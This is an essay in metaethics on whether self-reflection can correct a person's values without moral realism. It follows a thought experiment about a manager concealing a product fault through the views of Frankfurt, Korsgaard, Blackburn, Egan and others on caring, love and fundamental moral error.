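# Revising one's own values without moral realism: what self-reflection can correct and what outside critics add

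## What the question asks

People who change their values after thinking about them often say they saw a mistake. Philosophers in metaethics, which studies what value judgments are and whether anything makes them true, have long disputed what such a mistake could be. If standards of right and wrong exist regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, a person reflecting on her values is trying to match her values to those standards. Without such standards, it is much less clear what she is checking her values against, or what a critic of those values could be pointing to.

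Suppose Mara manages her family's firm, which makes heaters. She has learned that one model has a fault that can burn its users, and she is hiding the fault to spare the firm the cost of a recall. Now suppose there are two versions of her, who know the same facts and reason equally well, and differ only in what they care about. Divided Mara puts the firm first but also cares about its customers, and would care about them even if they stopped buying. Wholehearted Mara cares only about the firm and has no reservations about that.

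Each Mara now examines her own values. Divided Mara may notice that she has been avoiding the complaints file because the customers matter to her more than she has been admitting. Wholehearted Mara may also learn something, for instance that the fault is likely to come out and ruin the firm, but this would only give her a better plan for the same end. Suppose she has good grounds for thinking that the fault will never come out. Many people would still want to say that she is wrong not to care about the people she is letting burn themselves, but it is hard to say what she would be getting wrong.

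### Realism and its rivals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of those claims are true. Some accounts add that the facts are independent of human thought and practice, and this addition is the part that matters for Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates it with a diamond, which consists of carbon whatever anyone thinks but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. A realist who accepts the addition would answer that the wrongness of hiding the fault, like the diamond's composition, does not depend on what anyone thinks.

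Realism can cover normative standards in general, of which moral standards are one kind. Philosophers call a standard "normative" if it bears on what someone ought to do, think or value. Harry Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, describes "normative realism" as the doctrine that there are objective reasons for people to act in various ways, whether or not they know or care about those reasons. This broader version suits Mara's case better, because she treats her loyalty to the firm as giving her reasons, though it is not obviously a moral value. A normative commitment is any value, ideal, principle or attachment that a person treats as giving them reasons.

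Anti-realism is the view that no normative standard holds independently of the attitudes or standpoint of agents. Philosophers disagree about which views count as anti-realist, mostly because they disagree about what "independently" should mean, but the main forms are easy enough to tell apart in outline.

Expressivists hold that someone who calls the concealment wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval. In A. J. Ayer's early version, calling theft wrong was like naming it in a disapproving tone of voice. Simon Blackburn's later "quasi-realism" starts from a similar view but tries to justify talk of moral truth and error. Subjectivists hold that what a person has reason to do depends on what she herself wants or values, though "subjectivism" also has a narrower technical sense, the view that a moral judgment reports the speaker's own attitude. Constructivists hold that normative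 truths, so far as there are any, depend on what agents would agree to or endorse if they reasoned in some specified way. In Sharon Street's version, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for an agent if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Guardo classes this as a subjectivist view, so the labels overlap.

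Error theory also usually counts as anti-realism, but this inquiry sets it aside. Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments purport to be true, but think that none of them is, much as an atheist thinks of claims about what God wants. If Mara's old and new moral judgments are both untrue, she corrects nothing by moving from one to the other. J. L. Mackie, who coined the term "error theory", denied that there are reasons that hold regardless of what an agent desires, though a person can agree with him and still accept reasons that depend on an agent's ends. Such a person has given up on moral truth but can still ask whether Mara has reason to change. Only someone who denies every kind of reason must give up that question too. Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, describes that position as a kind of nihilism, on which there is "no ought, should, must, or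 reason at all".

### Objectivity without independent facts

Frankfurt and Korsgaard each explain how people assess their own motives, and both reject normative facts that are independent of us. Frankfurt argues from a regress: a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so one must already be able to tell important differences from trivial ones. He concludes that the regress can stop only at something a person cares about. A realist could answer that it stops at things that simply are important, and the regress alone does not rule this out.

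Korsgaard's objection bears on that answer. Realists, she argues, believe in intrinsically obligatory actions because they are already confident that they have obligations, so the belief cannot restore their confidence once something has shaken it. A person who asks whether she really must make some terrible sacrifice for the sake of morality is told only "Yes". If Korsgaard is right, independent facts would not settle the doubter's question, but it does not follow that there are none. *The practical turn in ethical theory* (2005) develops a realist response to her challenge, and the dispute is still open. Without settling it, we can ask what a correction of Mara's values could be if there are no independent normative facts.

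Neither philosopher concludes that any set of values is acceptable. Frankfurt considers normative reality objective in the sense that it is outside our voluntary control, because people cannot start or stop loving something just by deciding to. Korsgaard holds that practical questions have correct and incorrect answers because there are correct procedures for answering them. She calls this "procedural realism". The rival view, "substantive realism", holds that a procedure is correct because it tracks facts that exist independently of it.

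These kinds of objectivity have different implications for Mara. If what she cares about is not up to her, she can be mistaken about what it is, but other people may or may not care about similar things. If one procedure for answering practical questions is correct for every reasoner, it could show that Wholehearted Mara has gone wrong even though she knows exactly what she cares about.

Philosophers disagree about whether Korsgaard is an anti-realist. She remarks that in a trivial sense everyone who thinks ethics isn't hopeless is a realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports that some philosophers interpret constructivism as realist, others as anti-realist, and others as a third option. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) cite an argument that constructivism is a form of realism. On the definition given above, Korsgaard is an anti-realist, because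 she traces normative standards to the standpoint of agents who have to decide what to do. She would probably reject the label, because she takes anti-realists to deny normative truth altogether.

The classification matters because some critics think her argument tacitly depends on a realist premise about the value of humanity. If they are right, an anti-realist cannot simply adopt the corrections her theory allows.

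### Change, correction and doing it alone

Asking whether self-reflection can correct values raises three questions: whether reflection can change what someone cares about, whether that change is a correction, and whether the person could reach a correction without help.

The least controversial part is that reflection can change values. Korsgaard gives the example of Bernard Mandeville's ironic suggestion that politicians invented virtue to keep their human cattle in line. She says this may be no worse than other explanations of how moral practices arose, but we would not stay committed to those practices if we believed it. Similarly, Mara might put together some things she has always known and realise that her father preached family loyalty mainly so that she would work for little pay. She might then lose her devotion to the firm.

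A correction is a change of commitment that counts as an improvement by some standard the agent accepts. Mara's loss of devotion is a correction if she already thinks that nobody should give up years of their life because it suited someone else. If she has no such view and the discovery merely puts her off the firm, her values have changed but have not been corrected.

The definition leaves open when the agent must accept the standard by which a change counts as a correction. Suppose Divided Mara hides one fault after another until, some years on, the customers no longer matter to her. Looking back, she approves, because she thinks she used to be sentimental and now sees clearly. If approval afterwards were enough, this hardening would be a correction, and so would almost any change that brought its own approval with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for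 views on which moral truth is relative to each person's outlook. Someone who changes her mind can say that she has made progress from her current point of view, but from her past point of view the change will look like deterioration. Requiring her to accept the standard before the change may be too strict, since it could exclude cases in which a person comes to appreciate something she had no means of appreciating earlier. The most convincing corrections are probably those that the agent could recognise as improvements both before and after the change, and weaker cases will be harder to judge.

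Whether a person can correct her values without help is a separate question. Divided Mara may have everything she needs to correct herself and still fail, because she has a motive for not opening the complaints file. Someone who showed her the file would be helping her to a conclusion she already had the means to reach. Wholehearted Mara may be worse off. There may be no correction she could reach, and in that case it is unclear what anyone could help her to see.

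### Judging values by values

Mara can judge her values only by those same values. She cannot avoid this problem by setting them all aside. Frankfurt argues that a person who suspends every conviction and tries to ask from a neutral position what would be worth caring about "cannot even begin" to inquire, because what she should care about depends on what she already cares about.

Street's test makes the procedure look more orderly than it is. Mara checks one judgment at a time against the rest, which works as long as the rest are in order. Divided Mara can judge her loyalty to the firm by her concern for the customers and find it ruthless, or judge that concern by her loyalty and find it soft. Both values are her own, so she can't decide which to judge from just by noting that she holds it. Wholehearted Mara can judge her loyalty only by that same loyalty, so it passes.

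Some constructivists accept a circle of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill calls the vindication of practical reason "avowedly circular". If certain standards are fundamental to all reasoning, any defence of them either relies on them or shows that they were not fundamental after all. She does not regard this as a defect, and her point seems hard to escape. It applies to realists too. Realism does not guarantee that anyone can find out what the independent facts are, and because those facts do not depend on us, we could all be mistaken about them. Even if Mara believed in such facts, she would still have to start from her own judgments.

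The realist does keep one advantage, since on that view there is something for those judgments to be right or wrong about. Russ Shafer-Landau turns this into a dilemma for constructivists. Either nothing constrains the reasoning by which people arrive at their values, and the results are arbitrary, or the constraint existed before the reasoning began, and the realist was right. Frankfurt reports a related argument from Robert Adams that taking normative talk seriously includes watching for possible corrections, and that this concern to avoid mistakes favours the realist's picture of reasons. Anti-realists who want to speak of correction therefore need a constraint that comes from Mara's own standpoint but that she can still fail to meet.

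### What "alone" means

Everyone who reflects relies partly on what she has learned from others. Mara learned words like "loyalty" and "cheating", examples of when to use them, and her first moral rules from other people. On O'Neill's account, the dependence goes deeper, because reason gets its authority through public communication, and people learn what its principles require by submitting their claims to free and critical debate. If "alone" meant without relying on others at all, no one would ever have reflected alone, and there would be no point in asking what such reflection can do.

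So "alone" has to mean something weaker, which is that no one else is currently challenging the person. In self-reflection she uses only what she already knows, feels and values, wherever she first got it. Mara is still alone in this sense when she remembers her grandmother telling her never to sell what she wouldn't keep in her own house, or when she imagines a burned customer standing at the door. If a customer writes to accuse her, that is external critique. A laboratory report on the heater gives her a new fact without challenging any of her commitments, so it is neither self-reflection nor external critique, though what she then makes of it may be reflection again.

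So how far someone can get on her own depends partly on the people she has known. If Mara had grown up among people who talked about customers as marks, instead of with that grandmother, she would have less to draw on, even if she thought just as long and just as honestly.

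## How a value can be mistaken without an independent standard

A belief that the cat is on the mat is mistaken if the cat is somewhere else, whereas a desire for the cat to be on the mat is only unsatisfied. Bex-Priestley (2018) draws this contrast in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*. It is a problem for expressivists, who hold that value judgments are more like desires than beliefs. If Mara's judgment that the firm comes first is like a desire, it is hard to see how it could be mistaken.

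Expressivists can easily make sense of calling other people's values mistaken. Quasi-realists such as Blackburn usually say that to call a judgment true is just to make the judgment again. An expressivist who disapproves of hiding the fault can therefore say that it is true that hiding it is wrong, and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. But this only restates what she already thinks. As Gamester (2021) points out in *Fallibility without Facts*, it gives her no way to make sense of the thought that she herself may be mistaken. Someone who could not have that thought would have little reason to examine her values.

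### Blackburn's proposal

Most of the later discussion starts from a short passage in Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires certain qualities in people who form opinions: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people fall short in these respects and form bad opinions as a result. It would be "unpardonably smug" to suppose himself exempt, so he can think that some of his own opinions may come from the same defects. On this proposal, to think "I may be wrong" about a value is to fear that I would drop it if I became better informed, more coherent, more sensitive and so on.

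A person who doubts her own view judges what counts as an improvement by the qualities she admires, but whether her view would survive that improvement depends on facts about her and the world, and she can get it wrong. Blackburn borrows Otto Neurath's image of a boat whose crew must repair it at sea, since the inquirer relies on one part of her outlook while she inspects another. The proposal seems to supply the constraint that anti-realists needed.

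Divided Mara thinks she is justified in hiding the fault. She also thinks managers who decide without looking at the evidence decide badly, and she would say so about a competitor. If reading the complaints file would change her mind, her view fails a test she already applies to other people. She may suspect this, which would explain why she hasn't read the file.

Wholehearted Mara also admires good information. She has read the file carefully and noted which burns are likely to lead to lawsuits. Whether she has reason to doubt her values depends on whether she also admires sensitivity to other people's pain. If she regards it as a distraction, becoming more sensitive would not be an improvement by her standards. Greater sensitivity might well change her mind, but she would see that as no more reason to doubt her values than the fact that a blow to the head might change it too.

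However, Mara's standards may change as she improves. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, distinguishes changes she would approve of by her present standards, by the standards she ends up with, and by the standards she has at each stage. Ridge prefers the last, because if a view survives every series of changes approved in this way, its holder has no rational way to abandon it.

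Going stage by stage requires only that a person approve of each step as she takes it, so it allows for her coming to appreciate something she had no means of appreciating earlier. But many approved steps can take her a long way from anything she would approve of now. If Divided Mara had welcomed each small step of her hardening as a gain in realism, the whole process would count as a series of improvements.

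Bex-Priestley pictures the process as a chain of imaginary observers. I admire Irene, who is better informed and more sensitive than I am. Irene thinks Jon's position is better than her own, and if I trust her, I should take her word for it. The chain may end with someone settled, like Edna, who would change nothing about herself. It may also go on forever, run in a circle, or fork and lead to several settled observers who disagree with each other. Bex-Priestley hopes that his own path does not end with a settled eccentric, and on Blackburn's proposal it is hard to see what he could do beyond hoping and checking each step.

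### Egan's argument

A person's commitment is stable if it would survive every change that she would regard as an improvement. A fundamental error is a mistake in a stable commitment, so it need not concern anything important. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end. Their disagreement is fundamental if no change that either would regard as an improvement could resolve it. Conversely, a mistake in a person's most basic moral principle is not fundamental if she would drop the principle after a little more thought.

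In 2007 Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, granted that instability under improvement can explain many of our worries about being wrong, but argued that it cannot explain the worry about fundamental error. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A fundamental error of mine would be a view that is both stable and mistaken.
2. If a view of mine is stable, no improving change would lead me to abandon it.
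3. On Blackburn's account, a view of mine is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to abandon it.
4. So no view of mine can be both stable and mistaken, and I can know this before I examine any of my views.
5. Other people's views can be both, because I need not accept their standards of improvement.
6. So there is a kind of error to which other people are open and I am not.

The conclusion conflicts with the ordinary assumption that I have no special protection against moral error, which Blackburn relied on when he refused to exempt himself. It also looks unstable because, as Ridge notes, everyone else who accepts the account can infer that they have the same guarantee.

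Suppose Wholehearted Mara's devotion to the firm is stable. One of her burned customers can think that she is fundamentally wrong, but on Blackburn's account she cannot think this about herself. The customer also cannot think it about his own stable conviction that she ought to have warned him.

Egan's argument casts doubt on whether an anti-realist can say that a person may be wrong about something she could never correct, at least when that person is the anti-realist herself. It does not show that an anti-realist has fewer ways to correct her values than a realist has. If Mara's devotion is stable, no series of steps she approves of will lead her out of it, whether or not there are independent normative facts. Such facts would help her only if she could detect them without relying on her own standards, and they might not help even then. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's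 Good as Usual*, argues that knowing a mind-independent truth about what one ought to do does not settle what to do, which recalls Korsgaard's complaint about the realist who can only answer "Yes".

### Can I be stably wrong?

Blackburn replied in 2009 that the argument uses "improving change" in two senses. The definition of stability uses it for a change I would recognise as an improvement, while the account of error uses it for a change that really is one. He accepts that a view is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but denies that it is true if no change I could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. There may be improvements I would never recognise, and in that case step 4 does not follow.

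Ridge agrees that Egan slides between the two senses but thinks that a better version of the challenge survives. In 2015 Sebastian Köhler put it this way, asking expressivists to say what state of mind a person is in when she thinks "I may be stably wrong". This is a fair demand, because expressivists explain moral language by the states of mind it expresses. Köhler suggested that she would have to believe that no change she counts as an improvement would shift her view, and also approve of some course of changes that she thinks might shift it. Since the changes she approves of are the ones she counts as improvements, he concluded that the thought is inconsistent.

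Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* identifies another problem with Blackburn's reply. Blackburn holds that a false belief can always be improved by replacing it with the truth, so any belief that survives every improvement is true. But he wanted to explain the fear of moral error in terms of improvement, and the explanation is circular if improvement includes correcting moral error. Suppose someone tells Wholehearted Mara that a change she would never recognise as an improvement might undo her devotion to the firm. If she asks what makes it an improvement, the answer is that it would give her the right view.

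Ridge's own solution depends on the difference between "would" and "might". I can be confident that my pen would fall if I dropped it without ruling out that it might not, since a fairy might hold it up. The "would" claim is about situations close to the actual one, while the "might" claim is about everything I have not ruled out with certainty. Similarly, Ridge is confident that no improvement would lead him to give up his belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but he can't entirely rule out that a moral saint, whose word he would trust, would tell him otherwise. So he can say without contradiction that his belief is stable but that he might be mistaken.

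Gamester's objection to this seems right. It makes sense to think that the pen would fall but might not, although it makes no sense to think that it might both fall and not fall. Egan's worry has the second form, since it is that a view might be both stable and mistaken. In the remote situations in which Ridge is mistaken about pleasure, his belief was not stable after all. Ridge has usefully explained how a person can be unsure whether her view is stable, but not how a stable view could be wrong.

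Ridge also considers someone who is certain that no possible improvement would change her mind. He concedes that on his account she cannot think she might be mistaken, but he blames her rather than expressivism, since nobody should be that certain about any substantive moral question. Bex-Priestley answers that the problem does not depend on certainty. A person's view may be stable without her knowing it, and she can ask what would follow if it were. An expressivist has to accept that, necessarily, if a judgment of hers is stable, then it is true. A realist can deny this without difficulty, but an expressivist who denied it would have to think it possible that the judgment both must and might not survive the changes she approves of.

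Ridge had anticipated a similar argument. He says that when he imagines a version of himself who is beyond persuasion, he judges that person by his own present standards, which condemn dogmatism. This is a good reply if the imagined person has different standards, but it does not seem to answer Bex-Priestley's conditional, which is about my present judgments together with my present standards.

Beddor instead leaves improvement out of the analysis and treats "I might be mistaken" as an expression of less than full confidence. Beddor's example is Ava, who has written a term paper arguing that eating meat is wrong but knows that many smart people disagree. Even if she supposes that her belief would survive every idealisation, she can still give some probability to eating meat not being wrong. On this account, the thought that Egan said expressivists could not explain is coherent.

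This works only if expressivists can make sense of degrees of moral confidence. They can't equate confidence with strength of disapproval, because Mara might be almost sure that hiding the fault is slightly wrong, or only half sure that it is very wrong. Beddor builds on earlier proposals that treat a judgment of wrongness as an attitude towards blaming. The severity of the blame then corresponds to how wrong Mara thinks the act is, and the degree to which she plans to blame corresponds to her confidence.

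If Beddor's analysis succeeds, it may be the best account of what people mean when they admit that they might be wrong. It is less useful to someone who wants to correct her values. Suppose Wholehearted Mara has made every improvement she can recognise, and her devotion has survived, but she still has a doubt. Beddor can describe the state she is in, but the analysis doesn't help her decide what to do about the doubt.

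### Accepting the limit

Bex-Priestley agrees with Egan about what expressivism implies but argues that the implication does little harm. An expressivist could avoid special immunity by denying that anyone's stable view can be mistaken, either because she expects all inquirers to converge in the end or because she regards people who settle elsewhere as different rather than wrong. Bex-Priestley finds neither option believable because he cannot accept that a perfectly coherent torturer would be speaking the truth, so he accepts the immunity. He can still doubt every one of his moral views, including the most basic, but he cannot coherently believe that his false ones cannot be corrected. He has to find out by observation whether other people have false moral views that cannot be corrected, and he has not yet met anyone he believes does.

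He even counts the result as an advantage, because a realist has to explain why we, rather than the torturer, have access to the moral facts. An expressivist can't coherently think of herself as cut off from the moral truth, so she doesn't need to answer the sceptic. Chamberlain makes a related argument in *Moral realism, quasi‐realism and moral steadfastness*. People refuse to doubt some obvious moral claims even when they believe that many others disagree, and Chamberlain holds that quasi-realism, unlike realism, can vindicate the presumption that this refusal is often rational.

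But the same reassurance is available to everyone. If Wholehearted Mara becomes an expressivist, she too must conclude that if her devotion to the firm is stable, she is right. Bex-Priestley can object that she lacks qualities that make someone a decent moral inquirer, and she can answer that he is sentimental. His position is consistent, but a guarantee that both sides have cannot help either of them find out who is mistaken, and at most keeps them from giving up on inquiry.

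Lenman tries to remove the asymmetry by asking what is wrong with smugness. He treats it as a vice of people who have to settle disagreements with each other, and the opposite vice is having no confidence in one's own convictions. His remedy is reciprocity, which means that I should not demand that you be more open to changing your mind than I am. He thinks that people who argue normally presuppose that their disagreement is not fundamental, and that they are usually right about this. He sees no point in calling aliens wrong if they disagreed with us about nearly everything.

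This is sensible advice about how to argue, but it does not answer Egan's point, which is about what each side can coherently think. Gamester asks what we should say if the aliens come to live on Earth. The question is more pressing for Wholehearted Mara, because her heaters are already in her customers' houses. Gamester makes a similar complaint about Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who point out that a person may reasonably keep her view when an equally competent person disagrees. That is true, but she should still be able to accept that the other person could be right.

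### Pooling other people's improvements

Gamester's own theory keeps Blackburn's idea but changes whose improvements count. It starts with a single person, whose outlook includes her values and her judgments about what makes one outlook better than another. She could reach various other outlooks through steps that are each an improvement by the standards of the outlook she has at the time. An outlook is a resting point for a judgment if she would hold the judgment there and keep it however much further she improved. Her possible improvements "favour" the judgment if, whichever outlook she reaches through them, she is at such a resting point or can still reach one. In the first version of the theory, a judgment is determinately correct if my possible improvements favour it, and determinately incorrect if they favour its contradictory.

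Suppose Divided Mara could settle permanently on either disclosing the fault or hiding it, depending on whether she started with the complaints file or with her father's old letters. Then her possible improvements favour neither verdict, and for this decision she might as well flip a coin. If she applies this first version of the theory to herself, the matter is indeterminate. Gamester compares such matters to exactly how hard one may tap a stranger on the shoulder before the tap becomes an impermissible punch. Further inquiry would not reveal a precise limit.

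This first version is still smug, since it gives my outlook a special role only because it is mine. Gamester therefore pools the possible improvements to my outlook with those to other people's reasonable outlooks. A judgment is determinately correct only if every improved outlook in the pool favours it. If two reasonable people would settle permanently on opposite verdicts, neither verdict is determinately correct, and neither person has an advantage. So I can wonder whether one of my stable views concerns a question with no determinate answer, but I still can't suppose that the view is determinately wrong unless I suppose that expressivism is false. Gamester thinks this supposition is enough to explain why it seems coherent to think that the view is determinately wrong.

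The question of which outlooks are reasonable is itself about values, and Gamester answers it by asking which ones I would come to accept as reasonable if I improved. I may exclude someone because she is less informed or less sensitive than I am, which is different from excluding her because she is not me.

One worry is that too much will turn out to be indeterminate, including whether it is permissible to eat meat or carry out the death penalty. Gamester replies that a disagreement is fundamental only if the people involved *could* not change their minds through improvement, which is a much stronger claim than that they will not. He suspects that reasonable people who defend eating meat could change their minds in this way. He adds that realism would be hardly more attractive if such disagreements were common, because realists would have to say that many reasonable people have no hope of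 reaching the truth.

Of the replies that give improvement a central role, Gamester's seems the most promising, because it lets a person give a reason for treating someone else's stable view as mistaken. Divided Mara can cite Wholehearted Mara's insensitivity to what the burns are like. But Wholehearted Mara does not regard sensitivity as a merit, and she can exclude Divided Mara for being muddled. The two may then apply the same theory and reach opposite verdicts, each on grounds she finds principled. An expressivist should expect this, since she never claimed to have a neutral standpoint, but it means the theory can't provide a neutral way to decide between them.

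The dispute may matter less than it seems for the choice between realism and its rivals. Bex-Priestley thinks his conditional marks a real difference between them. But Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists, who hold that normative properties are nothing over and above descriptive ones, can copy quasi-realists' moves, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If so, some realists may be no better placed than Blackburn to explain fundamental error.

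### The corrections that remain

None of this prevents an anti-realist from recognising more ordinary mistakes. There are at least four kinds, and they overlap in part with Frankfurt's own list:

- A commitment may rest on a false belief. Divided Mara may put the firm first because she thinks a recall would cost her parents their house, when the accounts show that it would not.
- She may misapply a principle. Her grandmother told her never to sell what she wouldn't keep in her own house, and she tells herself that hiding a fault in heaters she has already sold is not selling. If she accepts the rule because she thinks nobody should expose strangers to risks she would not take at home, it covers the hidden fault too.
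- Her commitments may conflict. She cannot fully protect both the firm's profits and the customers' safety, and she has been acting as if she could.
- A commitment may be unstable under improvement. Even if she has no false beliefs and has noticed no conflict, she might drop the commitment if she imagined a customer's injury more vividly, and she may admire people who imagine such things vividly.

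Few would dispute the first two kinds. Realists and expressivists can both accept them, and they apply to Wholehearted Mara as well as to Divided Mara. If Wholehearted Mara hides the fault because she wrongly believes that nobody will discover it, she has made a mistake by her own standards, though correcting it would not change her devotion to the firm.

Conflict is more difficult, because finding a conflict between two commitments does not show which should give way. A person who does not mind being inconsistent may not even agree that she has a problem, although she will find it hard to act on both commitments at once. Instability is disputed in more ways. Philosophers disagree about which of a person's changing standards should count, what to say when different series of improvements would lead her to different commitments, and whether a commitment that survives every such series could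 still be mistaken. If it could, she could not discover this through steps she would regard as improvements.

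## Frankfurt on what reflection can correct in what we care about

Frankfurt gives what he claims is a complete list of the ways a person can be wrong about what matters to her. Both the list and the claim that it is complete depend on his account of what happens when someone steps back from a desire and decides what attitude to take toward it.

### From wanting to caring

Frankfurt describes animals and small children as doing whatever they most strongly feel like doing. Adults can also notice a desire and react to it, for instance by wishing they were rid of it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt calls such reactions second-order desires, because they are desires about desires. He is most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire but no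 second-order volition if he wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug.

Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it, struggles against it and always loses. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he wants to win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade. Frankfurt says a person who sides with a desire "identifies" with it. Because the unwilling addict identifies with his wish to abstain, he can meaningfully say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own.

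In the 2004 lectures, Frankfurt applies this idea to reasons, arguing against philosophers who think that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. He imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son comes to him out of nowhere and horrifies him, and he denies that he would have even a slight reason to act on it. The desire only gives him the problem of whether to accept it, and so give it some place among his priorities, or to disown it and give it none. People normally accept their desires, and they need not do so enthusiastically or deliberately, so Mara may have identified with her loyalty to the firm without ever deciding to.

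Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, doubts that desires are usually the raw impulses that this picture requires. He imagines a teacher who wants to keep a pupil out of the lead in the school play because her father is his hated rival. The teacher may judge that this is a bad reason, but the pleasure the father would get still strikes him as a reason to keep her out. For Scanlon, having a desire usually involves something seeming to be a reason, and a person who rejects the desire judges that it only seemed to be one. If he is right, stepping back is more like assessing apparent reasons than taking sides among impulses. Frankfurt's view is that whether the assessment is correct depends on what the person cares about.

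A person can identify with a desire and still not care about its object. Frankfurt's example is an idle wish to flick away a crumb, which he is content to act on but would not mind losing. Caring about something means wanting it and wanting to keep wanting it. If Divided Mara noticed that she had stopped thinking about her customers, she would see this as a lapse and try to recover her concern.

### Love and the limits of the will

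Love, in Frankfurt's sense, is a kind of caring that a person does not choose. She cares about what she loves for its own sake, would accept no substitute for it, and treats its interests as her own. The object can be a person, a group, a tradition or an ideal, so Mara can love the firm. Love creates reasons without needing any itself. Frankfurt points out that children seem valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and that this love does not usually come from judging the children to be exceptionally valuable.

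A person who loves something cannot help loving it or treating its good as a reason for action. The unwilling addict cannot help craving the drug either, but he gives in to the craving against his will, whereas a lover endorses the love that constrains her. Frankfurt uses the term "volitional necessity" only for constraints that the person endorses.

Sometimes a person discovers a volitional necessity when she finds that she cannot do what she had planned. Scanlon discusses a case that Frankfurt takes from the novel *The Eustace Diamonds*. Lord Fawn thinks it a good idea to question an estate steward about his fiancée's behaviour, but when he tries, the conversation revolts him so much that he can't go on. Frankfurt points out that this revulsion is not against Fawn's will. But part of what revolts Fawn is having to discuss such an intimate matter with a man of low class. The fact that Fawn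 endorses the limit shows that it is his own, but not that he would be worse off without his snobbery.

Frankfurt thinks that some volitional necessities are part of human nature. People generally cannot help wanting to stay alive, to avoid crippling injury, to have some contact with others and to escape endless boredom. Other necessities, such as Mara's devotion to one firm, depend on a person's character and history.

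### Why nothing is important in itself

Frankfurt uses his regress argument to show that only facts about what Mara can't help caring about could settle what she *should* care about, even though they may not seem to, since any claim that a thing is important must finally rest on something a person cares about. A thing can still be important to people who know nothing about it. The ancient Greeks had never heard of vitamins, but vitamins were important to them because they cared about their health.

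What a person should care about therefore depends on what she does in fact care about. In a footnote, Frankfurt leaves open whether to count also what she would care about if she were properly acquainted with it, and says that his account could easily absorb this change. The change could matter a great deal in Wholehearted Mara's case. She knows the same facts about the burns as Divided Mara, but she may never have sat with someone who was burned. If doing so would make her care, then on the modified account the customers may already be important to her, even though she feels nothing for them. Frankfurt does not pursue this possibility.

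Frankfurt's regress argument is weaker than he suggests. He argues that we cannot *know* whether something is important until we can tell which differences are important, but he draws a conclusion about what importance is. Preventing burns might be important even if nobody could prove it without assuming that something else is important.

Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, raises a different doubt. Frankfurt calls the question of how to live "systematically inchoate", because a person cannot say what would count as a good answer until she has more or less answered it. Moran replies that when we inquire into ordinary facts, we also have to begin with beliefs and standards we have not yet justified. This is harmless as long as we can revise them later. So Mara may have to start from what she already cares about, without that settling where she should end up.

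Frankfurt regards that authority as objective because, although it lies inside the will, we cannot control it voluntarily. But as Moran observes, we have immediate control over very little of what we do, and even getting to work in the morning takes more than a decision. We do not have immediate control over our beliefs either. Mara cannot just decide to believe that the heater is safe, but evidence can change her mind. Similarly, she did not choose her love, but that does not show that reasoning has no bearing on it.

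### The corrections Frankfurt allows

A person may discover that her loves conflict. Frankfurt's example is someone who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind, and finds that pursuing one interferes with the other. He recommends learning more about each, because this will often make clear that the person cares more about one of them. Divided Mara might find out how many people a recall would put out of work, and what it is like to recover from a burn. She might then realise that she could live with the recall but not with the burns. She might equally realise the opposite, in which case Frankfurt's view seems to imply that she has most reason to go on hiding the fault.

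A person may also misunderstand what she loves or fail to foresee what loving it requires. Suppose Divided Mara loves the firm as a maker of heaters that her grandmother would have been happy to keep at home, and then learns from old records that it has been hiding faults for decades. Frankfurt says that love can turn out to be misguided in this way, but it is unclear how, since he also holds that love does not rest on reasons. If Mara never loved the firm *because* it was honest, its dishonesty does not remove her grounds for loving it. The discovery might end her love, but a long illness might also do that without showing that her love was misguided.

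Frankfurt can reply that learning more about the things we love may reveal conflicts we had not noticed. If Mara also loves honesty, the old records count against her devotion to the firm. But then many mistakes about what we love will matter only because they hid a conflict with something else we love.

Finally, a person may misunderstand herself, because motives are hard to identify and people often do not know what they can bring themselves to do until they try. Divided Mara may think she is determined to hide the fault, draft a letter assuring her customers that the heater is safe, and find that she cannot sign it. She then learns something about her will that she had not learned by thinking about her priorities.

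Mara's inability to sign is not conclusive evidence that she loves her customers, however. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) describes someone who is reluctant to move away from her family and feels guilty at the thought, but only because of her upbringing, not because of what she now thinks she should do. Mara's inability might similarly come from childhood training about lying, or from fear that someone will find out. To decide whether it comes from love, she has to ask whether she endorses it, and she may get that wrong too.

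When Mara learns that the customers matter to her more than she had admitted, she corrects a belief about what she loves, though the love itself may not have changed. Her commitments can still change as a result. For example, she may begin to treat the customers' complaints as reasons to act rather than as a nuisance.

### Nothing else to get right

Frankfurt holds that once people have learned as much as they can about themselves and the things they care about, no further substantive corrections are possible: "There is nothing else to get right." A person can still fail what she loves through ignorance or betray it through self-indulgence, but Frankfurt treats these as problems of competence and character.

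If two people have finished inquiring and still want incompatible things, we may have no convincing basis for saying that either is mistaken. Frankfurt says that they may have no choice except "to separate or to slug it out". He admits that this is discouraging but calls it a fact of life. The same conflict can arise within one person, who must then cut off part of herself or live with the turmoil. So Divided Mara could learn everything about the firm, the customers and herself, and still have no answer.

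Frankfurt's treatment of love also relies on a large simplification. He remarks that people are usually so conflicted that often the most we can say is that part of them loves something and part does not. But for simplicity, he stipulates that lovers never waver. Their love is wholehearted, meaning they have no reservations that would move them to give it up.

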